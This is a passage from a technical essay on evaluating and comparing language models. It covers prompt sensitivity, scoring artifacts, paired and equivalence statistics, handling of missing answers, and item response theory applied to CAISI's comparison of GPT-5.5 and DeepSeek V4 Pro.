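The within-item part was about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two proprietary ones. These shares are of little use for judging comparisons between models, because they are calculated for one model at a time and so combine the shared prompt effect with the interaction. They also include noise, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. In addition, changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right in the final score.

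The HELM harness usually gives every model the same plain prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with that prompt and four alternatives, including two produced by software that searches for good instructions and worked examples. When each model got its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows average scores for three of the five prompts.

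| Model | HELM's usual prompt | New template | New template with a request to reason | Gain from the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | −0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 9.7 |

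Asking the models to reason before answering accounts for most of the improvement. Then using prompts found by search raised the average over all models only from 66.2% to 66.3%. o3 Mini gained nothing from being asked to reason, presumably because it reasons anyway. With HELM's usual prompt, therefore, o3 Mini was reasoning while the other five models mostly weren't. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the usual prompt but trailed it by less than a point when both had their best prompts.

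Asking the models to reason also cut the proprietary GPT-4o's lead over the small open-weight Qwen3 4B from 13.2 points with HELM's usual prompt to 6.7. This interaction between prompt and model is real, but it comes from how much the models reason, so an evaluator who tried twenty paraphrases of the usual prompt might never have found it. Some of the other changes in ranking were between models with such close scores that chance could explain the changes.

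Companies that build products usually tune the prompt for the model they use. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, did this for five models from 2024, three proprietary and two open-weight, on eight datasets. GPT-4o suggested improved instructions for each model, and the software kept a suggestion only if it raised the score on a separate set of examples. To compare the rankings before and after, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

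τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average rank correlation was 0.23, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five models form ten pairs, so on average about six pairs kept their order and four swapped. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, an open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters ranked first after tuning.

These results probably overstate the effect of tuning. Sadjoli and colleagues tuned each prompt only once, so some of the swaps may reflect luck in the search. They also kept the models anonymous, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

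### When the scoring causes the difference

The prompt often affects whether a model gives its answer in a form the harness recognises. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this effect explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the results both with each benchmark's traditional automatic method and with an LLM judge that compared the model's answer with the correct one.

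On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the traditional method compares the log-probabilities of the answer options. The score of the open-weight Gemma 2 under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates was 0.30 with the traditional method and 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means the rankings were identical.

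Rankings can also be stable without a judge. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional method already recognised equivalent formulas, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. In the multiple-choice tests, the judge scored answers that the models had written out, so part of the improvement may come from letting the models write out their answers rather than from using a judge.

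Some instability remained. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open-weight models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions, and on 48% of them the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. It was probably guessing on many of them, and a small change in the prompt can easily change a guess, even with better scoring.

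The risk is greater when the answer has to follow an output schema, a fixed structure with named fields and permitted values. If the harness gives no credit for anything else,

score = share of answers in the required form × accuracy among those answers

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a prompt can change a score. The researchers, who work at PayPal, asked models to predict the outcomes of real product and policy changes, using one of five labels: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. The open-weight Qwen3-32B, which they had fine-tuned for the task, scored 73% (8 of only 11 cases) with the prompt from their own application and 0% with a generic prompt. The weights, cases and scoring code were the same, but the models responded to the generic prompt with labels of their own, such as "rollback". The fine-tuned model was the most sensitive of the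 three tested this way, because its training had tied it closely to one format.

A low share of usable answers also makes it hard to tell what a model can do. A much smaller fine-tuned model in the same study gave 15 usable answers out of 50, and 3 of them were right, so it scored 6% (30% usable × 20% correct). We can't infer from that score how many of the other 35 questions it would have got right if its answers had been usable.

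Khedar and colleagues also ran a larger test with 50 cases, in which they added a passage that defined the five labels and discouraged hedging.

| Model | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 62% | 78% |

Without definitions of the labels in the prompt, the fine-tuned open-weight model was significantly better than all three proprietary ones. With them, it was 2 points behind Sonnet 5, and its remaining leads were no longer statistically significant. The original prompt had mostly tested whether a model could guess what the researchers meant by the labels, and the answer format was not the main problem. Without the definitions, Sonnet 5 chose "mitigate" in 36 of the 50 cases, although that was the right label in only 10. With them, it chose "mitigate" in 16.

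The scores for Opus 4.8 call for some caution because the researchers used that model to help decide the correct answers. But the experiment shows how an unclear prompt can favour an open-weight model trained for the task as easily as a developer's preferred prompt can favour a proprietary one.

An evaluator can find format failures by saving the raw answers and rescoring them with a more tolerant method, as Arora and colleagues did with their sentiment labels. Khedar and colleagues recommend publishing the share of usable answers next to every score. Unclear instructions are harder to detect, since every answer may be in the right format. One sign is that a model gives the same label far more often than it should.

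### Are reasoning models less sensitive?

Epoch AI thinks wording now matters little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks. When it tested gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the score differences between prompts and between temperatures were not statistically significant, but the benchmark has so few questions that the test could easily have missed an effect of a few points. The test also covered only one model, so it could not show whether changing the prompt or temperature affects some models more than others.

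Other results support this. In the HELM experiment, o3 Mini's average score varied by only 2.3 points across the five prompts, while Qwen3 4B's varied by 12.6. *ReasonIF* (2025) found no significant difference between two wordings in how well three open-weight reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) split its variance much as above and found that prompts, including their interaction with models, contributed little compared with other sources. Ordinary chat training also seems to reduce prompt sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that chat models are less sensitive than their base models, and that adding one worked example to the prompt reduces sensitivity substantially.

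But averages can hide large changes on a single benchmark. On GPQA, o3 Mini scored 57.6% with HELM's usual prompt and 66.6% with the new template, even though the new template contained no instruction to reason. Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason only slightly reduced the drop in score caused by typos, missing words and extra spaces, from 2.8 points to 2.4. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by more than 5 points, but the model was running with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

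When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the three mathematics benchmarks. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, each on a labelled line. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8* (2026), lists the same prompt for the company's own mathematics tests. CAISI notes that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt but doesn't explain why. GLM-5.2 was already running with maximum thinking, so the prompt probably didn't help by making it reason. The labelled answer line may have made its answers easier to extract.

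CAISI also doesn't specify which models received this prompt. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably didn't. Their mathematics scores in the July assessment match, after rounding, the ones CAISI published in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, before GLM-5.2 came out. CAISI probably reused those scores, which it had obtained without Z.ai's prompt. There is no similar evidence for the Claude models in the July table.

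| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |

GLM-5.2 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek on two of the three benchmarks. If its scores were 5% lower, it would be behind on all three. DeepSeek might also have gained from a prompt like Z.ai's, though its scores were already so high that they had little room to improve. It was reasonable for CAISI to use the developer's recommended prompt, but these results can't establish which of the two open-weight models is better at mathematics.

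Reasoning models are probably less sensitive to prompt wording than the models of 2024. The evidence on answer formats is much weaker, and most of it comes from models at least a year old.

### Choosing prompts for a fair comparison

The simplest remedy is to give both models the same set of prompts and average the difference between their scores. Let σ_I be how much A's lead varies between prompts because of the interaction, and σ_N how much it varies between runs because of noise. For P prompts with R runs each, the average lead has a variance of

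σ_I² / P + σ_N² / (P × R)

Repeating a prompt reduces only the noise term, while adding prompts reduces both terms. If σ_I and σ_N are both 3 points, the typical error is 3.1 points with one prompt run ten times and 1.3 points with ten prompts run once each, for the same number of requests. In the three-prompt example, A's leads of 4, −2 and 4 average 2 points with a standard error of 2, which is weak evidence that A is better.

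This calculation assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of the ones people might reasonably use. It doesn't make sense to average over choices such as whether the model may reason or how the harness scores answers. An evaluator who is unsure about such a choice should report a separate result for each option.

A model's average score across prompts is a good guide to how it will perform for someone who writes a sensible prompt and doesn't tune it. For a public service, where customers phrase their requests in many different ways, the score on the worst prompt may be more useful. A company that will tune its prompt needs to know each model's score on the prompt that works best for that model.

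The best score is also the easiest to get wrong. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 prompts on three small open-weight models, using five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, between three and five different prompts came first for each model and benchmark. The researchers suggest penalising prompts with unstable results by choosing the one with the highest value of

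average score − z × standard deviation / √(number of samples)

where a larger z gives a stronger penalty. This helped in some tests and hurt slightly in others. As with scaffolds, the final score has to come from separate questions.

Choosing prompts for only one side can change a ranking, even unintentionally. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six open-weight embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts on each of 11 datasets. One model rose from fifth place to third when it had its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. When the others had their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first.

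A comparison of best scores should therefore tune the prompts for every model with the same number of candidates, the same examples and the same search method. Aali and colleagues did this for their six models, and even the most expensive search cost less than $10. Equal tuning can still favor some models, because a developer may have spent months finding a good prompt for its own model, and a search method may write prompts in a style that suits some models more than others.

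If a developer recommends a prompt, the evaluator can run every model with and without it. CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks have 143 questions in total, so this check would have added only 143 questions per model for each run.

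## Deciding whether two backends differ or are equivalent

Suppose an evaluator has checked both endpoints, chosen the prompts, and run 500 items once on each of two backends. A gets 80% right and B gets 77%. Behind these scores are four counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 |

A leads B by 15 items, or 3 percentage points. The evaluator may want to know whether A is really better, or whether B is good enough to replace it. These are separate questions, and 500 items are too few to answer either.

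### Comparing the same items

The simplest calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests. A score of p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.79 points for A and 1.88 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(1.79² + 1.88²) = 2.60 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so A's lead is 3 ± 5.1 points.

This overstates the uncertainty, because both backends answered the same items. If the items happened to be easy, both scores went up and the lead hardly changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends taking the difference on each item first. An item counts as +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they had the same result. With b items right for A only and c for B only, the average difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

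SE = √( [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n )

In the example, the paired standard error is √(0.1291/500), or 1.61 points, so A's lead becomes 3 ± 3.15 points. Pairing cuts the margin of error by more than a third without any extra data, but the interval, from −0.15 to 6.15, still includes zero.

The test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses only the 65 items on which one backend was right and the other wrong. If the backends were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of 40 or more heads in 65 tosses is about 4%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. This result seems to contradict the interval because the test looks for a difference in one direction only. That suits the paper, which compares compressed models with their originals to see whether compression did any harm. Someone comparing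 a proprietary model with an open-weight one usually can't say beforehand which should be worse. Counting both directions doubles the 4% to about 8%, and switching to the one-sided test after seeing A in front would be invalid.

With enough items, a paired comparison can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 items and found that it scored 0.79 points lower with its attention step at 8-bit precision. Chance alone would produce a loss that large less than once in 50,000 tries.

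Pairing requires a record of which items each backend got right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a study that kept the result of every item but didn't link the items across conditions, so its claim of equivalence within 5 points rests on the averages of three runs. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), the paired standard error of a lead is about the same as the standard error of one model's score on most benchmarks, so readers who have only published scores can use the latter as a rough estimate. Here that gives 1.79 points, close to the true 1.61.

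### More repeats or more items

The margin of ±3.15 combines two kinds of noise. A different 500 items of the same type might have suited B better (item noise), and the same backends might have answered these items differently on another run (generation noise). If each backend answers every item K times, Miller gives the variance of the lead as

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here ω² is how much the true difference between the backends varies from item to item, and σ_A² and σ_B² are how much each backend's results vary on a single item. Repeats shrink only the last two terms, while extra items shrink all three.

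In the example, the three terms add up to 0.129 when K is 1, but you can't tell from a single run how much of that is generation noise. The table gives the margin of error for two possibilities.

| Generation noise | 500 items, once | 500 items, ten times | 5,000 items, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 of 0.129 | ±3.15 | ±1.92 | ±1.00 |
| 0.03 of 0.129 | ±3.15 | ±2.80 | ±1.00 |

For the same number of answers, new items give more precision than repeats in both rows. But benchmarks have a limited supply of items. GPQA Diamond has only 198, so an evaluator who wants more precision from it has to repeat them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to weigh the number of items and trials against their budget. A small pilot with several answers per item will show whether more items or more trials would add more precision for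 the same budget.

Repeated runs are often worthwhile because they reduce generation noise, which Wang usually found to be the larger source of noise when comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats them as independent. Pairing the scores by problem lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.

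Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to 0 to remove generation noise, but Miller advises against it. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the generation noise but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score can change too. If the chances instead run from a third to 100%, the average rises from 67% to 75%. Wang found the same trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, another coding test. Item noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and generation noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

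Identical scores on every run do not show that a ranking is reliable. Two models that guess at 100 true/false questions but always repeat their guesses might score 50 and 52 every time, though the second is no better. Wang points out that the error bars of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents, cover only the variation between runs and so leave out item noise.

Item noise matters only if the claim goes beyond the items in the test. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of this kind). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether an endpoint reproduces a published score, but finding out which model is better at science requires generalized accuracy.

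Related items cause a further problem. Questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, so they hold less information than the same number of unrelated questions. If dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference, Miller's formula for grouped items amounts to

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [Σ over items in the group of (dᵢ − d̄)]² )

The deviations within each group are summed before they are squared, so positive and negative ones mostly cancel when the items are unrelated but accumulate when they are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error of a model's score. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages each, grouping by problem nearly doubled the standard error.

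If the 500 items in the example were five questions on each of 100 passages, and the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and A's lead would be 3 ± 4.7 points. Repeated answers to one item also form a group, so ten answers to each of 500 items can't count as 5,000 independent results. Some benchmarks contain groups by design. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy prompts as 136 families of four variants and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families.

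### No significant difference is not equivalence

It would be a mistake to conclude from the interval of −0.15 to 6.15 that A and B are equally good. If A's true lead is 3 points, a test with 500 items will detect it only 46% of the time. For 80% power, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.129 / 0.03² ≈ 1,125 items

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With about 550 items, the power to detect a true lead of 3 points would be only 50%, because the observed lead must reach 3 points to be significant and it falls below the true lead half the time. With GPQA Diamond's 198 items and a similar rate of disagreement, a single run has 80% power only for gaps of about 7 points or more.

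Miller similarly calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a paired variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. But it also assumes no generation noise, so 1,000 is still a sensible minimum.

To show that B is good enough, the evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that B is worse than A by at least the equivalence margin m, and accepts B only if the results rule this out:

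accept B if (A's lead) + 1.645 × SE < m

The left-hand side is a one-sided 95% upper bound on B's deficit. In the example it is 3 + 1.645 × 1.61 = 5.6 points, so B fails with a margin of 5 points. The table shows the results for other numbers of items if the proportions stayed the same.

| Items | 95% interval for A's lead | Upper bound on B's deficit | A shown to be better? | B shown to be within 5 points? |
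|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.0 to 10.0 | 8.9 | No | No |
| 500 | −0.1 to 6.1 | 5.6 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 4.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 3.8 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 items or more, A is better and B is still good enough. These findings don't conflict, and a company could reasonably switch to B if it costs less.

An equivalence test also checks the other direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), requires the results to rule out a lead of m or more for either A or B, so the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −m and m. Someone replacing a model rarely needs this, since they won't object if B is better. The test is useful for checking a claim that an endpoint behaves like its reference, because an unusually high score would also suggest a difference.

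The number of items needed depends on how often the backends disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where d is the share of items that exactly one of the two gets right, and the true difference is assumed to be zero. In the example d is 13%, so a 5-point margin requires about 320 items. If B is really 3 points behind, only 2 points of the margin are left, and the requirement rises to about 2,000. If B is really 5 points behind, no number of items will do.

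Singh calculates from public records of compressed models and their originals that a 2-point margin typically takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 749 on GPQA. GPQA is harder but needs fewer questions because the models disagreed on it less. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples these numbers. Two unrelated models will usually disagree more than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them will take more questions.

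Singh's figures are also too low for TOST, the test they are meant for. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, but TOST requires passing both, and two equally good models have only a 60% chance of doing so. Raising that chance to 80% takes 39% more items, or about 3,000 on MMLU. The original figures are right for a non-inferiority test.

### Choosing the margin

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible". Once a result is known, it is easy to choose a margin that it will pass. In the example, calling B "equivalent within 5.7 points" only restates the upper bound and doesn't show whether a buyer could accept a deficit that large. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins but calls them exclusion bounds, not evidence of equivalence.

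Researchers who do set a margin often justify it by comparing it with other differences in their data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the best group of models was 30 to 48 points away from the next. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical difference between human raters. Both papers also report results for other margins, so readers can apply their own.

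A buyer can do better by basing the margin on costs. If B saves 10 cents per request and each extra error costs $2 to fix, 5 extra errors per 100 requests cancel the saving. The margin should then be below 5 points, perhaps 3, so that the remaining saving justifies the work of switching. This works only if the test measures the errors that cost money. For an agent, the margin should apply to whole tasks, because small differences per step add up. Dangerous errors need a separate, much smaller margin.

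### When an endpoint is "at parity"

In its Endpoint Accuracy Index, Artificial Analysis treats a non-significant difference from the reference as parity. Suppose the reference is 100%, one endpoint scores 97% ± 4, and another scores 98% ± 1. The first is labeled at parity, although its true score could be 93%, while the second is labeled significantly below the reference, although its true score is very probably 97% or higher. A buyer who can accept a 5% loss has good evidence that the second endpoint is acceptable but not that the first is, even though only the first is labeled at parity.

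"Parity" should require the whole interval to lie above a limit set in advance, such as 95%. The intervals are based on variation between repeats, so they account for generation noise on the index's items but not for uncertainty about how the endpoint would do on other items.

Epoch AI similarly concluded that developers rarely overstate their GPQA Diamond scores after finding no significant differences between eight developers' reported scores and its own measurements. Each test alone is weak evidence for this. For example, Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and Epoch AI measured 67.0%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the data are compatible with an overstatement of 7 points. But the reported scores were on average only 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, which is much stronger evidence than the eight separate tests.

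### The cost of testing many measures

If two identical backends take 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the example, this widens the margin of error from ±3.15 to ±4.9 points and raises the number of items needed to detect a 3-point gap from 1,125 to about 2,140. An evaluator can avoid much of this increase by naming one main measure in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

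A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used it to compare three successive OpenAI models on each of 900 items, with 50 answers per item from each model. They called an item changed if the difference was significant and the success rate had moved by at least 20 points, practically equivalent if the 95% interval for the difference lay within ±20 points, and inconclusive otherwise. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a quarter of the items on IFBench, a test of following instructions, were inconclusive even after 50 answers per model. If the only labels had been changed and unchanged, these items would have been counted as unchanged.

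Evaluators can also combine benchmarks into one verdict. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways: pooling all the items, testing the benchmark with the clearest drop, and combining the p-values of the separate tests. Pooling works best when a fault lowers every score a little, while testing the clearest drop works best when the fault affects only one benchmark. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three methods detects a loss. This could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, though the increase was smaller in their simulations.

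Requiring model B to pass several non-inferiority tests makes it more likely to be rejected even when it is good enough. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) judged replacements for the model in a commercial question-answering service on correctness, refusals and style. A company that switches only if B passes on every measure doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a B that is unacceptably worse on one measure would still have to pass the test for that measure. But if B is good enough and has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, its chance of passing all three is 51%.

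Someone who runs many equivalence tests and reports the ones that passed needs to correct for multiple comparisons. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021), 17% of the tests showed equivalence before correction and 8% after.

### Missing answers

All of these calculations assume that both backends answered every item. Suppose that 20 of B's 115 wrong answers were missing, 15 of them on items that A got right. The gap between A and B then depends on how the evaluator counts the missing answers.

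| Treatment of B's 20 missing answers | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 80.0% | 77.0% | 3.0 |
| Leave them out of B's score | 80.0% | 80.2% | −0.2 |
| Leave those items out for both | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0.0 |
| Assume they would all have been right | 80.0% | 81.0% | −1.0 |

The right choice depends on why the answers are missing. If the connection failed or the provider refused requests under heavy traffic, the evaluator should run the items again and report the failure rate separately. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports an experiment where about 6% of the samples failed. Over 95% of the errors came from outside infrastructure and arrived in bursts, so most of the failed samples had probably failed before the model wrote anything. Failures like these make a result less precise but don't bias it toward either backend.

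Timeouts can bias the comparison, because a model is more likely to run out of time on items that need long reasoning. Retrying until an answer arrives favours shorter attempts. It is better to raise the limit, or to count a timeout as a failure if real users would face the same limit. A harness should never retry just because it can't parse an answer, since that gives the backend a second chance at the item.

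Refusals, badly formatted answers and answers that hit the output limit are part of how a backend behaves. Xu and Wu count them as failures because a customer can't use them. *JMed48k* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, adds that a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by declining the hard questions. That benchmark also counts an answer as wrong if the evaluators have lost the record of it, which keeps the number of items constant but penalises the model for the evaluators' mistake.

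Leaving refusals out can distort a comparison badly. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one LLM judge refused a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another refused none of the same prompts. Dropping the refusals leaves a sample that is no longer random, because the model's behaviour determined which items remain. The paper therefore gives worst-case bounds, which show how far the result could move if the missing answers had all gone one way or the other. In the table, A's lead could be anywhere from −1 to 3 points before any allowance for sampling error. The two ends of that range lead to different decisions, so the evaluator needs to settle the rule for counting refusals.

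Even when both backends return every answer, the rule for scoring badly formatted answers can create or remove a gap between them. On IFBench, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scorer ignored surface formatting. The evaluator should choose a rule that suits the backend's role before seeing the results, apply it to both backends, and publish the number of errors, timeouts, refusals and unreadable answers for each.

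## Measuring a capability gap across many benchmarks

In April 2026, CAISI tested the proprietary GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 averaged 86.6% and V4 Pro 72.1%, a lead of about 14 points. But the lead averaged 4 points on six benchmarks and 35 points on the other three. If CAISI had used six similar mathematics tests instead of three, the overall lead would have been 11 points.

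### Why average percentages mislead

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) describes the same problem within a single benchmark. Two models may do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones, so the gap between them depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. Let W be how far the questions would have to move, on average, along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to match the mix a user cares about. Let L be the steepest rate at which one model's lead changes along that scale. The measured lead can then be off by at most L × W. For example, if the lead grows steadily from 0 on the easiest questions to 40 points on the hardest, L is 40, and if W is 0.1, the error is at most 4 points. With an even spread of difficulty as the target, Sun and colleagues found that W was at least 0.1 for 10 of 25 popular benchmarks.

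Percentages also compress differences near the top of the scale. Improving from 50% to 59% eliminates about a fifth of a model's mistakes, while improving from 90% to 99% eliminates nine tenths of them, but both count as 9-point gains in an average.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) was developed for exams. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In its one-parameter form, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

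P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 95% if it is three units higher. Software fits the statistical model by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). For two models A and B attempting the same task,

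odds for A / odds for B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

Task difficulty cancels out when comparing two models' odds of success, so a single number describes the gap between them on every task. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks well enough. But using a single number assumes that if model A has twice model B's odds of solving a geometry problem, it also has twice B's odds of solving a hacking puzzle.

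The one-parameter form of item response theory (IRT) doesn't solve the problem of choosing benchmarks. When all models attempt the same tasks, each model's estimated ability depends only on how many it solves, or on the weighted total if some tasks count more. IRT then ranks the models in the same order as an average would and changes only the distances between them.

A two-parameter form, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, adds a value for how sharply success on each item rises with ability. Items that weak models solve almost as often as strong ones then count for less. There are far fewer AI models than exam candidates to estimate these values from. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. However,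 Sun and colleagues got stable difficulty estimates with just 12 models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability. *Joint Estimation* also warns that "ability" means only performance in the tested domain under the tested conditions.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It hosted the model on rented GPUs and used the one-parameter form, which it considers simple and good at prediction. Among the benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, an agent must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. FrontierScience contains olympiad and research-level science problems, and ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles. The last three rows are mathematics competitions.

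| Domain | Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | No | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
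| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | IRT score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. ARC-AGI-2 is the only benchmark in its domain, so it counts three times as much as any of the mathematics tests. The three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst make up half the total weight of these nine. The full fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which may change these shares somewhat.

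The IRT scores are on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are

10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true figure is probably between 11 and 18. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is for V4 Pro.

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's predicted chance |
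|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

These predictions apply to single tasks, not to benchmark scores. A benchmark on which V4 Pro scores 50% may consist of tasks it nearly always solves and tasks it nearly always fails. If V4 Pro had a 95% chance of solving each task in one half and a 5% chance in the other, GPT-5.5's predicted score would be 71%, not 93%. This is one reason the gaps in CAISI's table look smaller than a 14-fold difference in odds suggests.

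### How a score becomes "months behind"

To express a gap in time, an evaluator finds the date when proprietary models first reached the open-weight model's score:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − date when the proprietary frontier reached the same score

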